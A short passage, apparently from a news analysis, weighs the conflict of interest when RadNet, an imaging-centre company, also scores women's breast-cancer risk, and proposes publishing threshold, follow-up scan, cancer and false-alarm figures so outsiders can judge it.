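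There are limits to this. RadNet's centres generally need a doctor's order before they perform an MRI, and the woman's insurer may refuse to pay for it. If appointments were scarce, RadNet would also have a reason to reserve them for the women at highest risk.

Common ownership could help patients too. Few eligible women have an MRI, and a centre that can calculate the risk, explain it and book the scan might help more of them get one. RadNet could also follow large numbers of women from their score to their later scans and diagnoses, which an independent software company would find difficult.

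Outsiders can judge whether the arrangement serves patients only if RadNet publishes the share of women who score above its threshold, the share who have another scan, and the numbers of cancers and false alarms that follow. If its centres recommended many more scans than other clinics for women with similar scores, but found few additional cancers, that would be a sign that commercial interest was influencing care.
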